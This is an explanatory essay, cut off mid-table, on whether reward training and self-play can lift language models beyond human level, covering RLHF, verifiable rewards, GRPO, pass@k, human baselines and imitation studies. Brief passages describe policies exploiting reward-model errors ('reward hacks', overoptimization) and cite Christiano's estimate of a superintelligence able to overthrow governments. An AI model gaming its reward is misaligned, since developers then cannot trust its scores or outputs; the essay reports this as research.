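# Can reward training and self-play take language models beyond human level?

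## How a language model is trained on a reward, and what counts as human level

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers first train it to imitate a very large body of human writing. In a later stage, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward may come from a second network that predicts human judgments, a program that checks the answer, the model itself, or self-play, in which the model competes against copies of itself.

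Imitation trains a model to match what people have already done. A reward doesn't have this built-in limit, because an answer that nobody has written can score higher than every human answer. Researchers disagree about whether reward training can take a language model beyond human level in practice, and for which skills. Much of the disagreement is about where the reward comes from and which humans the model is compared with.

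### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, the network receives the opening of a passage and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Training then adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, to make the actual next token more probable. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026), developers often pretrain on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more of web pages, books, code and documents.

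The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert's example is the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a web page might. The Allen Institute for AI trained the same base model further to make Tülu 3 405B, which names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

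Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first step from one behaviour to the other. People write example answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on those examples under the same next-token rule as before. For a prompt x and a human answer made of tokens y1, y2, y3 and so on, the quantity that training reduces is

loss = −[ log π(y1 | x) + log π(y2 | x, y1) + log π(y3 | x, y1, y2) + … ]

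Here π stands for the probabilities that the model assigns. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning a rule of this kind is a policy, and researchers use the same word for the model under training. The loss reaches zero only if the model gives probability 1 to every token the human wrote. (Subtracting the weights before fine-tuning from the weights afterwards gives a task vector, a record of what the training changed.)

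Matching human text is a different goal from writing well, for several reasons given in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The loss doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. It also trains the model to imitate every example, including the careless ones. Finally, the model always continues human-written text during training but continues its own in use, so it can drift into situations the examples never covered.

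### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write down a rule for good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these judgments into a reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to language models early on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the version that became standard, which has three steps after supervised fine-tuning.

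First, the developers collect comparisons. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and a paid judge ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI showed their judges between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, so judges can produce a lot of data with modest effort.

Second, they fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a network, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer, that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number r. For each pair the training loss is

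loss = −log sigmoid( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Applying it to the gap between the two scores gives the model's estimate of the chance that a judge picks the preferred answer. If the scores are equal, the estimate is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2, the estimate rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore pushes the scores apart in the direction the judges chose, and pushes hardest on pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order.

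This formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and both OpenAI teams set it so that the human-written examples score zero on average. The reward model then predicts that judges would prefer an answer scoring 2 to a human example with an average score about 88% of the time. The scale has no upper limit, so a model can keep raising its score long after it has outscored the people it imitated, though scores that high may no longer be meaningful.

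Third, they optimize the policy. The model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the weights to raise a penalized version of the score:

R = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) )

The first term is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The second is a penalty that compares the probability the policy now assigns to that answer with the probability the fine-tuned starting model assigned to it. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is β × log 10, or about 2.3β. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another.

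According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are somewhat reliable. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to give answers that score higher but are worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

The policy that maximizes the penalized objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_start(y | x) × e^(r/β). This means it reweights the starting model's probabilities by the reward, and the smaller β is, the stronger the reweighting. An answer that was very unlikely under the starting model can become common if its reward is high enough, but training can only find that answer if the model happens to produce it.

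For the third step, Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains an extra network, the value function, to predict the reward. It then makes an answer's tokens more likely if the reward is higher than predicted and less likely if it is lower. The difference between the actual and predicted reward is called the advantage. According to the RLHF Book, Lambert's online textbook, fine-tuning by imitation adjusts the model token by token towards a particular response, while RLHF works on whole responses and also gives the model examples of what to avoid.

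The choice of judges matters a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. The paper acknowledges that the method fits the model to the preferences of those contractors and the researchers who instructed them, not to human values in general.

### Rewards from a program, and the group-relative update

For some tasks, a program can determine the reward without predicting a judge's opinion. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run code against a set of tests. *Tülu 3* (2024) named training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made it famous. The first reasoning model in that work, R1-Zero, earned reward for a correct result and for laying out its answer in the required format, with equal weight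 on the two. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit those models' errors in long training runs.

People still write or collect the problems, reference answers and tests. But the program checks only the result, so the model can reach it by a method no person would use. A correct answer also earns the full reward even if the reasoning behind it is faulty.

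The usual algorithm for such rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO's value function is typically about as large as the policy itself and therefore expensive. GRPO does without it. For each question the policy writes a group of G answers, the scorer gives them rewards r_1 to r_G, and the group's own average serves as the forecast. The advantage of answer i is

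A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one. A clipping rule limits each step: once an update has changed a token's probability by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction, the objective offers nothing for changing it further.

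Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), and the policy writes 16 answers per question, as in DeepSeek-R1. If 4 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A correct answer has a larger advantage when it is rarer, reaching +3.87 if it is the only one of the 16. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the question, so GRPO needs problems that the model already solves some of the time but not always.

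GRPO and verifiable rewards often appear together but are separate choices. DeepSeekMath itself used GRPO with a learned reward model. The KL penalty has also become optional. Its coefficient was 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and 0.001 in DeepSeek-R1, which also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty. One of the original reasons for the penalty is weaker with verifiable rewards, because running a test does not become less accurate when the code is unfamiliar.

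### Counting attempts with pass@k

A model can try a problem many times at little cost, so a score has to state how many tries it allows. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of k sampled attempts. Taking exactly k samples gives a noisy estimate, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the now standard remedy. Draw a larger number n of samples for each problem, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of k out of the n contains at least one of them:

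pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. For a problem on which 2 of 200 samples are correct, pass@1 is 1% and pass@100 is 75%. Pass@1 measures how well the model does when it can give only one answer, while pass@100 indicates whether it can produce a correct answer at all.

Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is equivalent to having an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k samples. A user without such an oracle can't select answers this way, but can use best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-n is only as good as the reward. Comparing a model's pass@100 with a person's single attempt is fair only when a reliable checker is available.

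### Four meanings of human level

"Human level" can mean the level of the people whose text the model imitated. For Stiennon and colleagues, these were Reddit users who had summarized their own posts, often in haste. It can also mean the level of the judges, who may recognize a better answer than they could write, or of experts in the task. Or it can mean the best human result on record, the standard that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue met against Garry Kasparov.

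Published definitions of expert level vary. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) tabulates Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI scheme, which ranks a system against skilled adults: "competent" is the 50th percentile, "expert" the 90th, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" above all of them. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, sets expert level at the 95th percentile of human scores. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reserves "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of experts working together. It adds that human performance is not fixed, because people do better with better tools and textbooks.

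In practice the human figure beside a model's score often matches none of these closely. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that for six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a well-known language benchmark, the human baseline is the majority vote of five crowdworkers on 100 questions. DeepSeek-R1 uses the average entrant as its baseline for a mathematics contest. The choice of whom to recruit can by itself change the baseline a lot. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which tested whether people read "they" as one person or several, crowdworkers averaged about 69% and local students 81%, so a model scoring 75% would be above or below human level depending on which group the researchers had hired. *HumanVQA* (2026) found a human figure in only 49 of 101 benchmark reports.

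Chess ratings show how far apart the baselines can be. Suppose a language model learns chess by imitating club players rated 1500, and training on a reward for winning then raises its rating to 2000. Under the Elo formula, which converts rating gaps into expected results, the model would score about 95% of the points against the players it imitated. It would score well under 1% against Magnus Carlsen at his 2014 peak of 2882, the highest rating any person has reached.

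## Three views of whether a reward takes a model past people

Chess programs trained with the result of the game as their reward have become much better than the best human players. Most of what people want from a language model has no such result. Nobody can look up whether a joke is funny or a business plan is wise, so researchers disagree about what a reward would do for these skills. Some expect it to make any near-human model better than people. Others think reward training mainly brings out abilities the model learned in pretraining. Still others argue that a reward based on human judgment can improve a model only as long as the judges can tell better answers from worse ones. These views are partly compatible, and some researchers hold more than one.

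### A reward is enough

Linus Lee, a programmer who experiments with AI tools for reading and writing, made the boldest version of this argument in *Pushing language models beyond superhuman performance*, a short note from January 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about five weeks earlier.

Lee starts by observing that large neural networks easily become superhuman at whatever people explicitly optimize them for. His two examples are image classifiers, which he rates as human-level or better, and language models. Even a medium-sized language model is far better than any person at predicting the next token, the task its developers trained it on.

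He then explains that the same models were unimpressive at most other things because nobody had optimized them to be funny, to reason like a mathematician or to program better. They learned such skills only because the skills help with predicting text. Lee adds that networks are "lazy learners" and learn all the easy things before any of the hard ones. On a page of mathematics, grammar, notation and topic are enough to predict most of the tokens, and only a few depend on whether the argument is valid, so a model can lower its loss a long way before it has to learn about validity.

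If the weakness comes from indirect training, direct training should fix it. Lee says this requires a model that is already near human level at the task and "some kind of discriminator or reward model" for better performance, which developers could build from human feedback or self-play. Under those conditions, he says, models "rapidly supersede human performance for that task". He offers RLHF and task vectors as signs that this happens, but doesn't explain what task vectors contribute. For RLHF, he points to OpenAI's finding that trained models outperformed people. He probably means the work of Stiennon and colleagues, in which judges preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones.

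Lee doesn't say why starting near human level matters, but it's probably because reward training can only strengthen answers the model already produces. Once the model succeeds some of the time, the reward itself doesn't limit it to human level.

Passing human level can also look sudden when progress is steady. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made this point about chess in September 2026, according to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), a Chinese report of a discussion he hosted. The ratings of chess programs have climbed in a nearly straight line since the 1980s, yet human experts went from always winning to never winning. The Elo formula explains this, because a program's expected share of the score rises from about 9% when it is rated 400 points below the best player to 91% when it is rated 400 above.

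Lee ended by saying he suspected that superhuman reasoning, search and reading comprehension would "bootstrap itself from existing LLMs in 2023". For reasoning, at least, that was too early. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that developers made o1, o3 and GPT-5 by training a pretrained model further with large amounts of reinforcement learning, which dramatically improved its mathematics and software engineering. This is much like the method Lee had imagined, so the missed date counts against his timing more than his mechanism.

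Lee's argument is weaker in the step from his examples to his conclusion. When a model predicts the next token, the right answer is already in the text. But a model trained on a reward for being funny is training on a prediction of what certain judges will find funny. Lee treats the two cases alike, which is the main thing his critics dispute.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, share his confidence in rewards but are much stricter about where the reward may come from. Richard Sutton is a Turing Award winner, and David Silver, his former PhD student, led reinforcement learning at DeepMind. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects their essay to Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" argument that the largest advances in AI have come from machines that learn with a lot of computation and little built-in human insight.

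They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. They doubt that it can go much further, partly because developers are running out of high-quality text that could still improve a strong model, and partly because the text doesn't contain theorems that nobody has discovered. Generating synthetic text by a fixed procedure won't help for long, because the model will outgrow the procedure. They want a source of data that gets better as the model does, and trial and error provides one, since a stronger agent gets into more instructive situations. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with proofs by human mathematicians and then generated vastly more by trying out proofs in a program that checks them.

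They also cite the "reward-is-enough" hypothesis, which is more ambitious than Lee's conjecture. Lee imagines a separate reward for each skill, whereas the hypothesis is that maximizing even one simple reward could produce broad intelligence, because reaching a simple goal in a complicated world takes many different skills.

Silver and Sutton disagree with Lee about human feedback. In ordinary RLHF, a person reads an answer and decides whether it is good before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement" and want to replace it with "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened afterwards, such as exam results for a language tutor, resting heart rate for a health assistant, or tensile strength for a system that designs materials. A person can still supply a grounded reward, for example by reporting how a cake tasted after eating it, but an expert who rates the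 recipe is only predicting.

No single measurement captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to compute the reward. Given the goal "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts, and the user's reported satisfaction would gradually correct the combination. Because this reward is learned, it brings back some of the risk that the model will exploit the reward's errors. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice such errors and fix them step by step, but concede that nothing guarantees this.

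Grounding can also delay feedback. A proof checker returns a result quickly, but a drug trial takes years, and Silver and Sutton suggest that such delays may slow AI's self-improvement. Lee's word "rapidly" therefore fits proof checking much better than drug trials.

### Reward training brings out what pretraining already holds

At the 2016 NeurIPS conference, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning is the bulk, supervised learning is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. Pretraining is a form of unsupervised learning. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science has confirmed the metaphor, though he credits this "little bit of reasoning training" with dramatic gains.

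The first argument for this view is that a reward gives the model very little information. In pretraining, the model is given the correct token at every position, out of a vocabulary that may have 100,000 entries or more. A checking program that marks a 5,000-token solution right or wrong supplies at most one bit for the whole solution. Nobody could teach a model organic chemistry from scratch with so little information. If a model solves chemistry problems after reward training, it must have learned most of the chemistry beforehand, and reward training taught it when to use that knowledge.

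Several people who train models for a living describe the process in similar terms. They were the guests in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the September discussion in which Patel made his point about chess. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, co-founded OpenAI and led the RLHF work behind ChatGPT. Beren Millidge is chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open-source models, and Charlie O'Neill heads model training at Baseten.

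张 reports that when Millidge was asked why reinforcement learning had worked better than the field expected a year earlier, he gave much of the credit to the training that comes before it. Developers now add a stage called mid-training, in which the model is trained on large amounts of synthetic reasoning. He estimates that this takes the model about 80% of the way to its final form, and reinforcement learning then refines a policy that is already good. Millidge also sees an advantage in a reward that is a single bit, marking an answer right or wrong. A model that imitates a worked solution has to match every token of the reasoning, including the incidental ones, while the single bit carries only the information that matters.

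O'Neill made the related point that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights very little, which protects its general abilities but also limits how much new knowledge it can gain. Yet he said the training may raise a model's success rate on a single task from 0.5% to 90%. Lee's conjecture predicts this kind of jump, which is also consistent with the view that the model already had the ability. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a pass@200 of 63%, and the dispute over pass@k is largely about whether that should count as having the ability.

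Schulman had argued earlier, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2024, that a strong model needs little further training. He expected better models to learn to recover from their own mistakes with "just a little bit of data", or by generalizing from other abilities.

Some people who think a reward only draws out what a model learned by imitation still think the model can exceed the people it imitated. They argue that predicting people well takes more ability than those people have. An author may spend a week finding the answer that appears on the next line, but the model has to predict it without that time. The next number in a table of laboratory measurements depends on the chemistry, whether or not the chemist understood it. A model must also predict the writing of millions of authors, so it needs a combination of skills that no single author has.

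If a base model had superhuman abilities, it would seldom show them. When it continues an average student's essay, the best prediction is more average writing, mistakes included. Reward training would then work mainly by selecting which kind of author the model imitates, and could produce superhuman answers without teaching any new skill.

It is doubtful that real training achieves what perfect prediction would require. Pretraining stops well short of perfect prediction, and the tokens a model still gets wrong may be the ones that require unusual ability. Lee's remark about lazy learners supports this doubt. But according to 张, Schulman recalled in the discussion that some people in OpenAI's early days expected next-token training to fail because the important parts of a text make up so little of the loss that noise would obscure them. It worked anyway, which shows that pretraining can reach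 deeper skills than their small share of the loss would lead one to expect, though not that those skills exceed the best human ones. If pretraining only reaches the level of the best people in the data, a developer who wants more has to teach it through reinforcement learning, probably with far more training than it takes to draw out an existing skill.

### The judge sets the limit

Both arguments so far assume that higher reward means better work. With a reward model, it means work that the judges would probably prefer.

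Suppose a judge compares a sound proof with one that has a subtle gap. If the judge sees the gap and so picks the sound proof 90% of the time, the formula for training reward models gives that proof a score higher by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the judge can't see the gap and picks each proof half the time, the scores are equal and training doesn't favor the sound proof. If the flawed proof reads more smoothly and the judge picks it 60% of the time, it scores about 0.4 higher, and training makes the flaw more common.

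The same reward model can do all of this on different questions. As the policy improves, fewer of its answers contain mistakes that the judges can catch, and more of the remaining reward comes from whatever else impresses them. Training further against the reward then produces overoptimization.

Silver and Sutton argue that relying on human prejudgement usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on an agent's performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that the human rater fails to appreciate. They illustrate this with the history of science. An agent trained on human thoughts and expert answers 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in things, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their assumptions, which an agent judged only by its contemporaries'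 opinions can't do.

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, ask how a model can keep improving once it matches its supervisors. They think human feedback may stop being informative at that point, and give this as one reason to automate supervision.

Another complaint is that RLHF isn't true reinforcement learning, as the AI researcher Finbarr Timbers said on Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter and podcast. Lambert agreed that the setup is odd, because the environment in which the model acts is a reward model that the developers control. A chess engine's designers can't change what counts as checkmate, but a reward model's designers can change what counts as success by choosing whom to ask for judgments and what instructions to give them.

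The usual reply is that judging is easier than doing, so judges can train a model to write better than they do. Pooling many judges also helps because their random errors cancel out, but their shared errors remain, and a capable policy will learn to exploit them. Human judgment therefore still limits the model, but at a level above what the judges can do themselves. How far above must depend on the skill, since most people can tell whether a summary is clear but very few can tell whether a long proof is correct.

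Paul Christiano, who invented RLHF at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, worries about the same weakness but doesn't expect it to limit capabilities. According to Patel's introduction to their November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks that better graders and fixes for "reward hacks", in which a model gets its reward in a way its developers didn't intend, will help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. He puts the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, if nobody slows development down. He believes that a system could reach a dangerous level after training entirely inside a data center, which is hard to reconcile with Silver and Sutton's insistence on contact with the outside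 world.

### Where the practitioners disagree

None of the guests in the September 2026 discussion expected models to stop at human level. 张 reports that Schulman thought AI might surpass top human experts at all intellectual work on a computer within three or four years. Millidge guessed about five years, and O'Neill five to ten. Millidge added that many minor skills will lag because nobody will devote the computing power to them, even though a model could learn them. This matters for Lee's conjecture because, even if a reward is enough, somebody has to build one for each skill unless training on some skills improves the rest.

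Schulman regards that kind of transfer as real and surprising. He said the field depends on it heavily, and that nobody had a strong reason in advance to expect training on tasks with checkable answers to improve performance on tasks without them. If the transfer is strong, the limits of human judges matter less, because a model can learn to reason carefully on mathematics and then reason the same way about a business plan. Millidge also said that generalization from reinforcement learning already happens in practice. When Patel asked what could still prevent superintelligence by 2036, Millidge said that this generalization might fail. Models might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment, while a gap between those and the real world persists. He considered this unlikely.

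Schulman's own answer was that models' weaknesses limit their overall usefulness. They have worse judgment than people in some areas and can't check their own work well enough, so a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make its user a hundred times as productive.

张 also described a drawback of reinforcement learning that bears directly on Lee's hope for funnier models. He said that after such training, models return to the same story themes and character names, and their creative writing becomes less varied. A judge who sees one story at a time may not object, since each may be good by itself. The repetition shows up only across many stories, so a reward for single answers can't penalize it.

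O'Neill had more doubts about the training method than about the reward. He asked how far the present combination of transformers (the standard architecture of language models) and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that a chip could run. He pointed out that engineers kept the smooth line of Moore's law going with a series of separate inventions. If AI needs another invention of that size, language models may be unable to find it, and progress could level off. His example was the move from DeepMind's plan to solve intelligence through games to Alec Radford's choice at OpenAI to predict the next token of large amounts of text, a choice that no existing objective would have rewarded.

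Patel came away more convinced that progress would be fast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), an essay from November, he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in domains with checkable answers was a major reason. His forecast depends on AI research being enough like those domains, and O'Neill's example is a reason to doubt that for the most original part of the research.

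### The questions that divide them

The answer depends largely on what a reward adds to imitation. If optimizing for people's judgments only removes careless work from a model's output, then imitating a carefully chosen set of the best human examples should do about as well. Lee's view requires the reward to do more than this, and the fair test is to have the same kind of people write the examples and judge the results.

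A separate question is how far a model can improve on a learned reward before the reward stops tracking quality. The reward model's score will keep rising whether or not quality does, so researchers have to check it against fresh human judgments or facts that the judges didn't have. If quality rises with the score until the model is well past the judges' own work, Lee's conjecture still stands for skills like humor. If quality stops rising early, developers will have to rely on checkable rewards and hope that the gains transfer to those skills.

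Whether reinforcement learning creates ability is harder to settle, because the answer depends on how many attempts the base model gets. If the base model shows an ability once in 200 samples, the ability was clearly there in some sense. But an ability that appears once in a trillion samples was out of reach in practice, and a model that acquires it in training has gained something new. Changes in the weights, including the task vectors in Lee's note, are a second source of evidence.

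The final question is whether a model can supply its own reward or its own problems once people can no longer supply good ones. Millidge considers this the central difficulty of self-improvement. The system has to propose a goal, pursue it, judge the result and propose another, for a long time, without going off course. Yang and colleagues count a system as self-improving if the loop runs without people, and they allow it to use outside checkers and other models. Sutton is far less hopeful about synthetic data. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed call it "a big mistake" because the world is much more complex than any agent or simulator. This objection doesn't apply to chess, because its rules define the whole game and determine who won. But if two copies of a language model argue over a business plan, no rule determines which of them is right.

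## Imitating people compared with optimizing for their judgments

Lee's main evidence that training with a reward takes models beyond human level was an OpenAI experiment in which judges preferred the summaries of a model trained this way to human ones. The result can be attributed to the reward only if imitation alone would have done worse. That isn't certain, because under some conditions a model that only imitates can outperform every person it learned from.

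### Predicting the next token

Lee was also right that language models are far better than any person at predicting the next token. A month before his note, *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reported a direct comparison. Sixty people used a website that showed them passages of web text one token at a time, and they guessed each token before seeing it. Across 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a model 1,400 times smaller, beat every player. Practice hardly helped. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

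Part of the gap exists because tokens are often fragments of words, which people aren't used to guessing. Counting only whole words shrank the gap considerably.

A language model is also trained to give a probability to every token, not just to make a top guess. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, so the researchers ran a second game. They showed players two candidate tokens, one from the real text and one generated by a small model, and asked how likely each was. They used the answers to estimate people's perplexity, which is higher when a predictor gives the real text lower probability. A perplexity of 20 means being as unsure, on average, as when choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. People did worse than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. This estimate probably exaggerates their weakness, because the players could choose from only 11 ratios and some found the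 scoring confusing.

Better prediction does not make the models good writers. GPT-2 predicted text better than people did but wrote less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a predictor has to weigh every continuation the author might have chosen, while a writer needs only one good one. Prediction also depends on very broad knowledge, such as how often a rare surname turns up. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly objects that models may predict better than people because of stored knowledge, and that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning.

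### How a model can beat the players it imitates

Chess gives a cleaner test, because how well the imitator plays is easy to measure. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on the written records of games from Lichess, an online chess server. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, a second up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The models never saw a board or the rules, and they had no reward for winning. They learned only to predict the next character of the record. To rate them, the researchers had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three strengths.

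The first two models reached a rating of about 1500. The best estimate for the model capped at 1000 was nearer 1450. Under the Elo formula, a player with that rating would be expected to score about 93% of the points against the strongest players in the model's training data. The third model didn't exceed its cap of 1500.

The gain depends on temperature (T), a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Before picking a move, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the model gives one move 60% and another 40%, the split stays the same at T = 1, becomes 69% to 31% at T = 0.5, and becomes 98% to 2% at T = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues' models reached their best ratings at T = 0.001, where the model almost always plays its most probable move.

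At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator can't beat the best player it imitates. Its probabilities are the average of the players' probabilities, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's. At a low temperature, the model instead plays the move that the players as a group would choose most often, which amounts to a majority vote.

Voting helps when people make different mistakes. If five players choose independently between two sensible moves, and each has a 60% chance of finding the better one, the majority is right 68% of the time. With 101 such players, it would be right about 98% of the time. But if each player has only a 40% chance, the majority of five is right just 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them, because voting favors the more common answer whether or not it is correct.

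The chess models improved in the way this account predicts. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, mostly because of gains in a few positions where a weak player might blunder. At the lower temperature, the model also chose the engine's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

The third model's failure is also consistent with this explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Stronger players make fewer scattered mistakes that a vote can cancel, and more mistakes in common. In positions common enough to compare, the players' moves did vary less in the datasets with higher rating caps, though three datasets are weak evidence for the explanation.

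Voting is one of several ways an imitator can outperform the people it imitates. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about the rest. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This worked because the experts' wrong answers were spread over many alternatives, while their right answers were the same. If the experts share a misconception, voting fails, but the model can still learn the truth as long as people who know a subject write about it more than people who don't. The model can also combine facts. If one expert knows where a woman works and another knows which city that employer is in, the model may be able to say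 which city she works in, although neither expert could.

Lee therefore draws too sharp a contrast between imitation and reward. An imitator can beat each person in a group by removing their random errors and pooling what they know. It has no obvious way to go beyond that, and Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence of the model finding solutions an expert couldn't devise.

### The summarization experiment

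In the 2020 experiment that Lee probably had in mind, Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts that end in a "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), a one- or two-sentence summary by the poster. From about 3 million posts they kept 123,169 with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds were about relationships. The human summaries the models were compared with came from ordinary Reddit users, who weren't hired professionals and hadn't been asked to do their best.

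OpenAI took care over its judges because in an earlier project the judges had liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor. It hired them through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labeling companies, trained them, paid them by the hour and dismissed the weakest. A judge first read each summary without the post and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. Then the judge read the post and marked a preference on a nine-point scale. This time judges and researchers agreed on 77% of a sample of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

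The team collected 64,832 comparisons, trained reward models on them, and used PPO to optimize language models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. In the final test, judges compared each language model's summaries with those written by the posters themselves.

Judges preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the human ones 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times larger, which had only imitated the human summaries, 43% of the time. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback, the figure was about 70%.

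Length explains part of this. A longer summary can cover more of the post, and the models trained on feedback had learned to use most of the 48 tokens allowed. To correct for length, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the judges' choices from each summary's source and the ratio of the lengths. At equal lengths, the larger model's preference rate fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length also accounted for about a third of its lead over the imitating model of the same size.

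Judges also scored summaries from 1 to 7. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model earned a perfect 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human summaries and 20% for the imitating model. It gained most on coverage. In one example, a 20-year-old asks for advice about a date at the beach. His own summary says he's terrified and asks what to bring. The feedback model's summary adds that this is his first ever date and that the couple will cycle there.

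Voting can't explain the difference between the models, because the researchers ran all of them at a temperature of zero. The imitating model had the same chance to cancel out the posters' random errors, and it still did slightly worse than the posters. Voting probably helps less with summaries than with chess moves. Many players will choose the same good move, but two people hardly ever write the same good summary, so the most probable wording may not be one that most writers would endorse.

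The result was weaker on news. The researchers gave the Reddit-trained models articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, without further training, and had judges score the summaries:

| Summary | Average length (characters) | Score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
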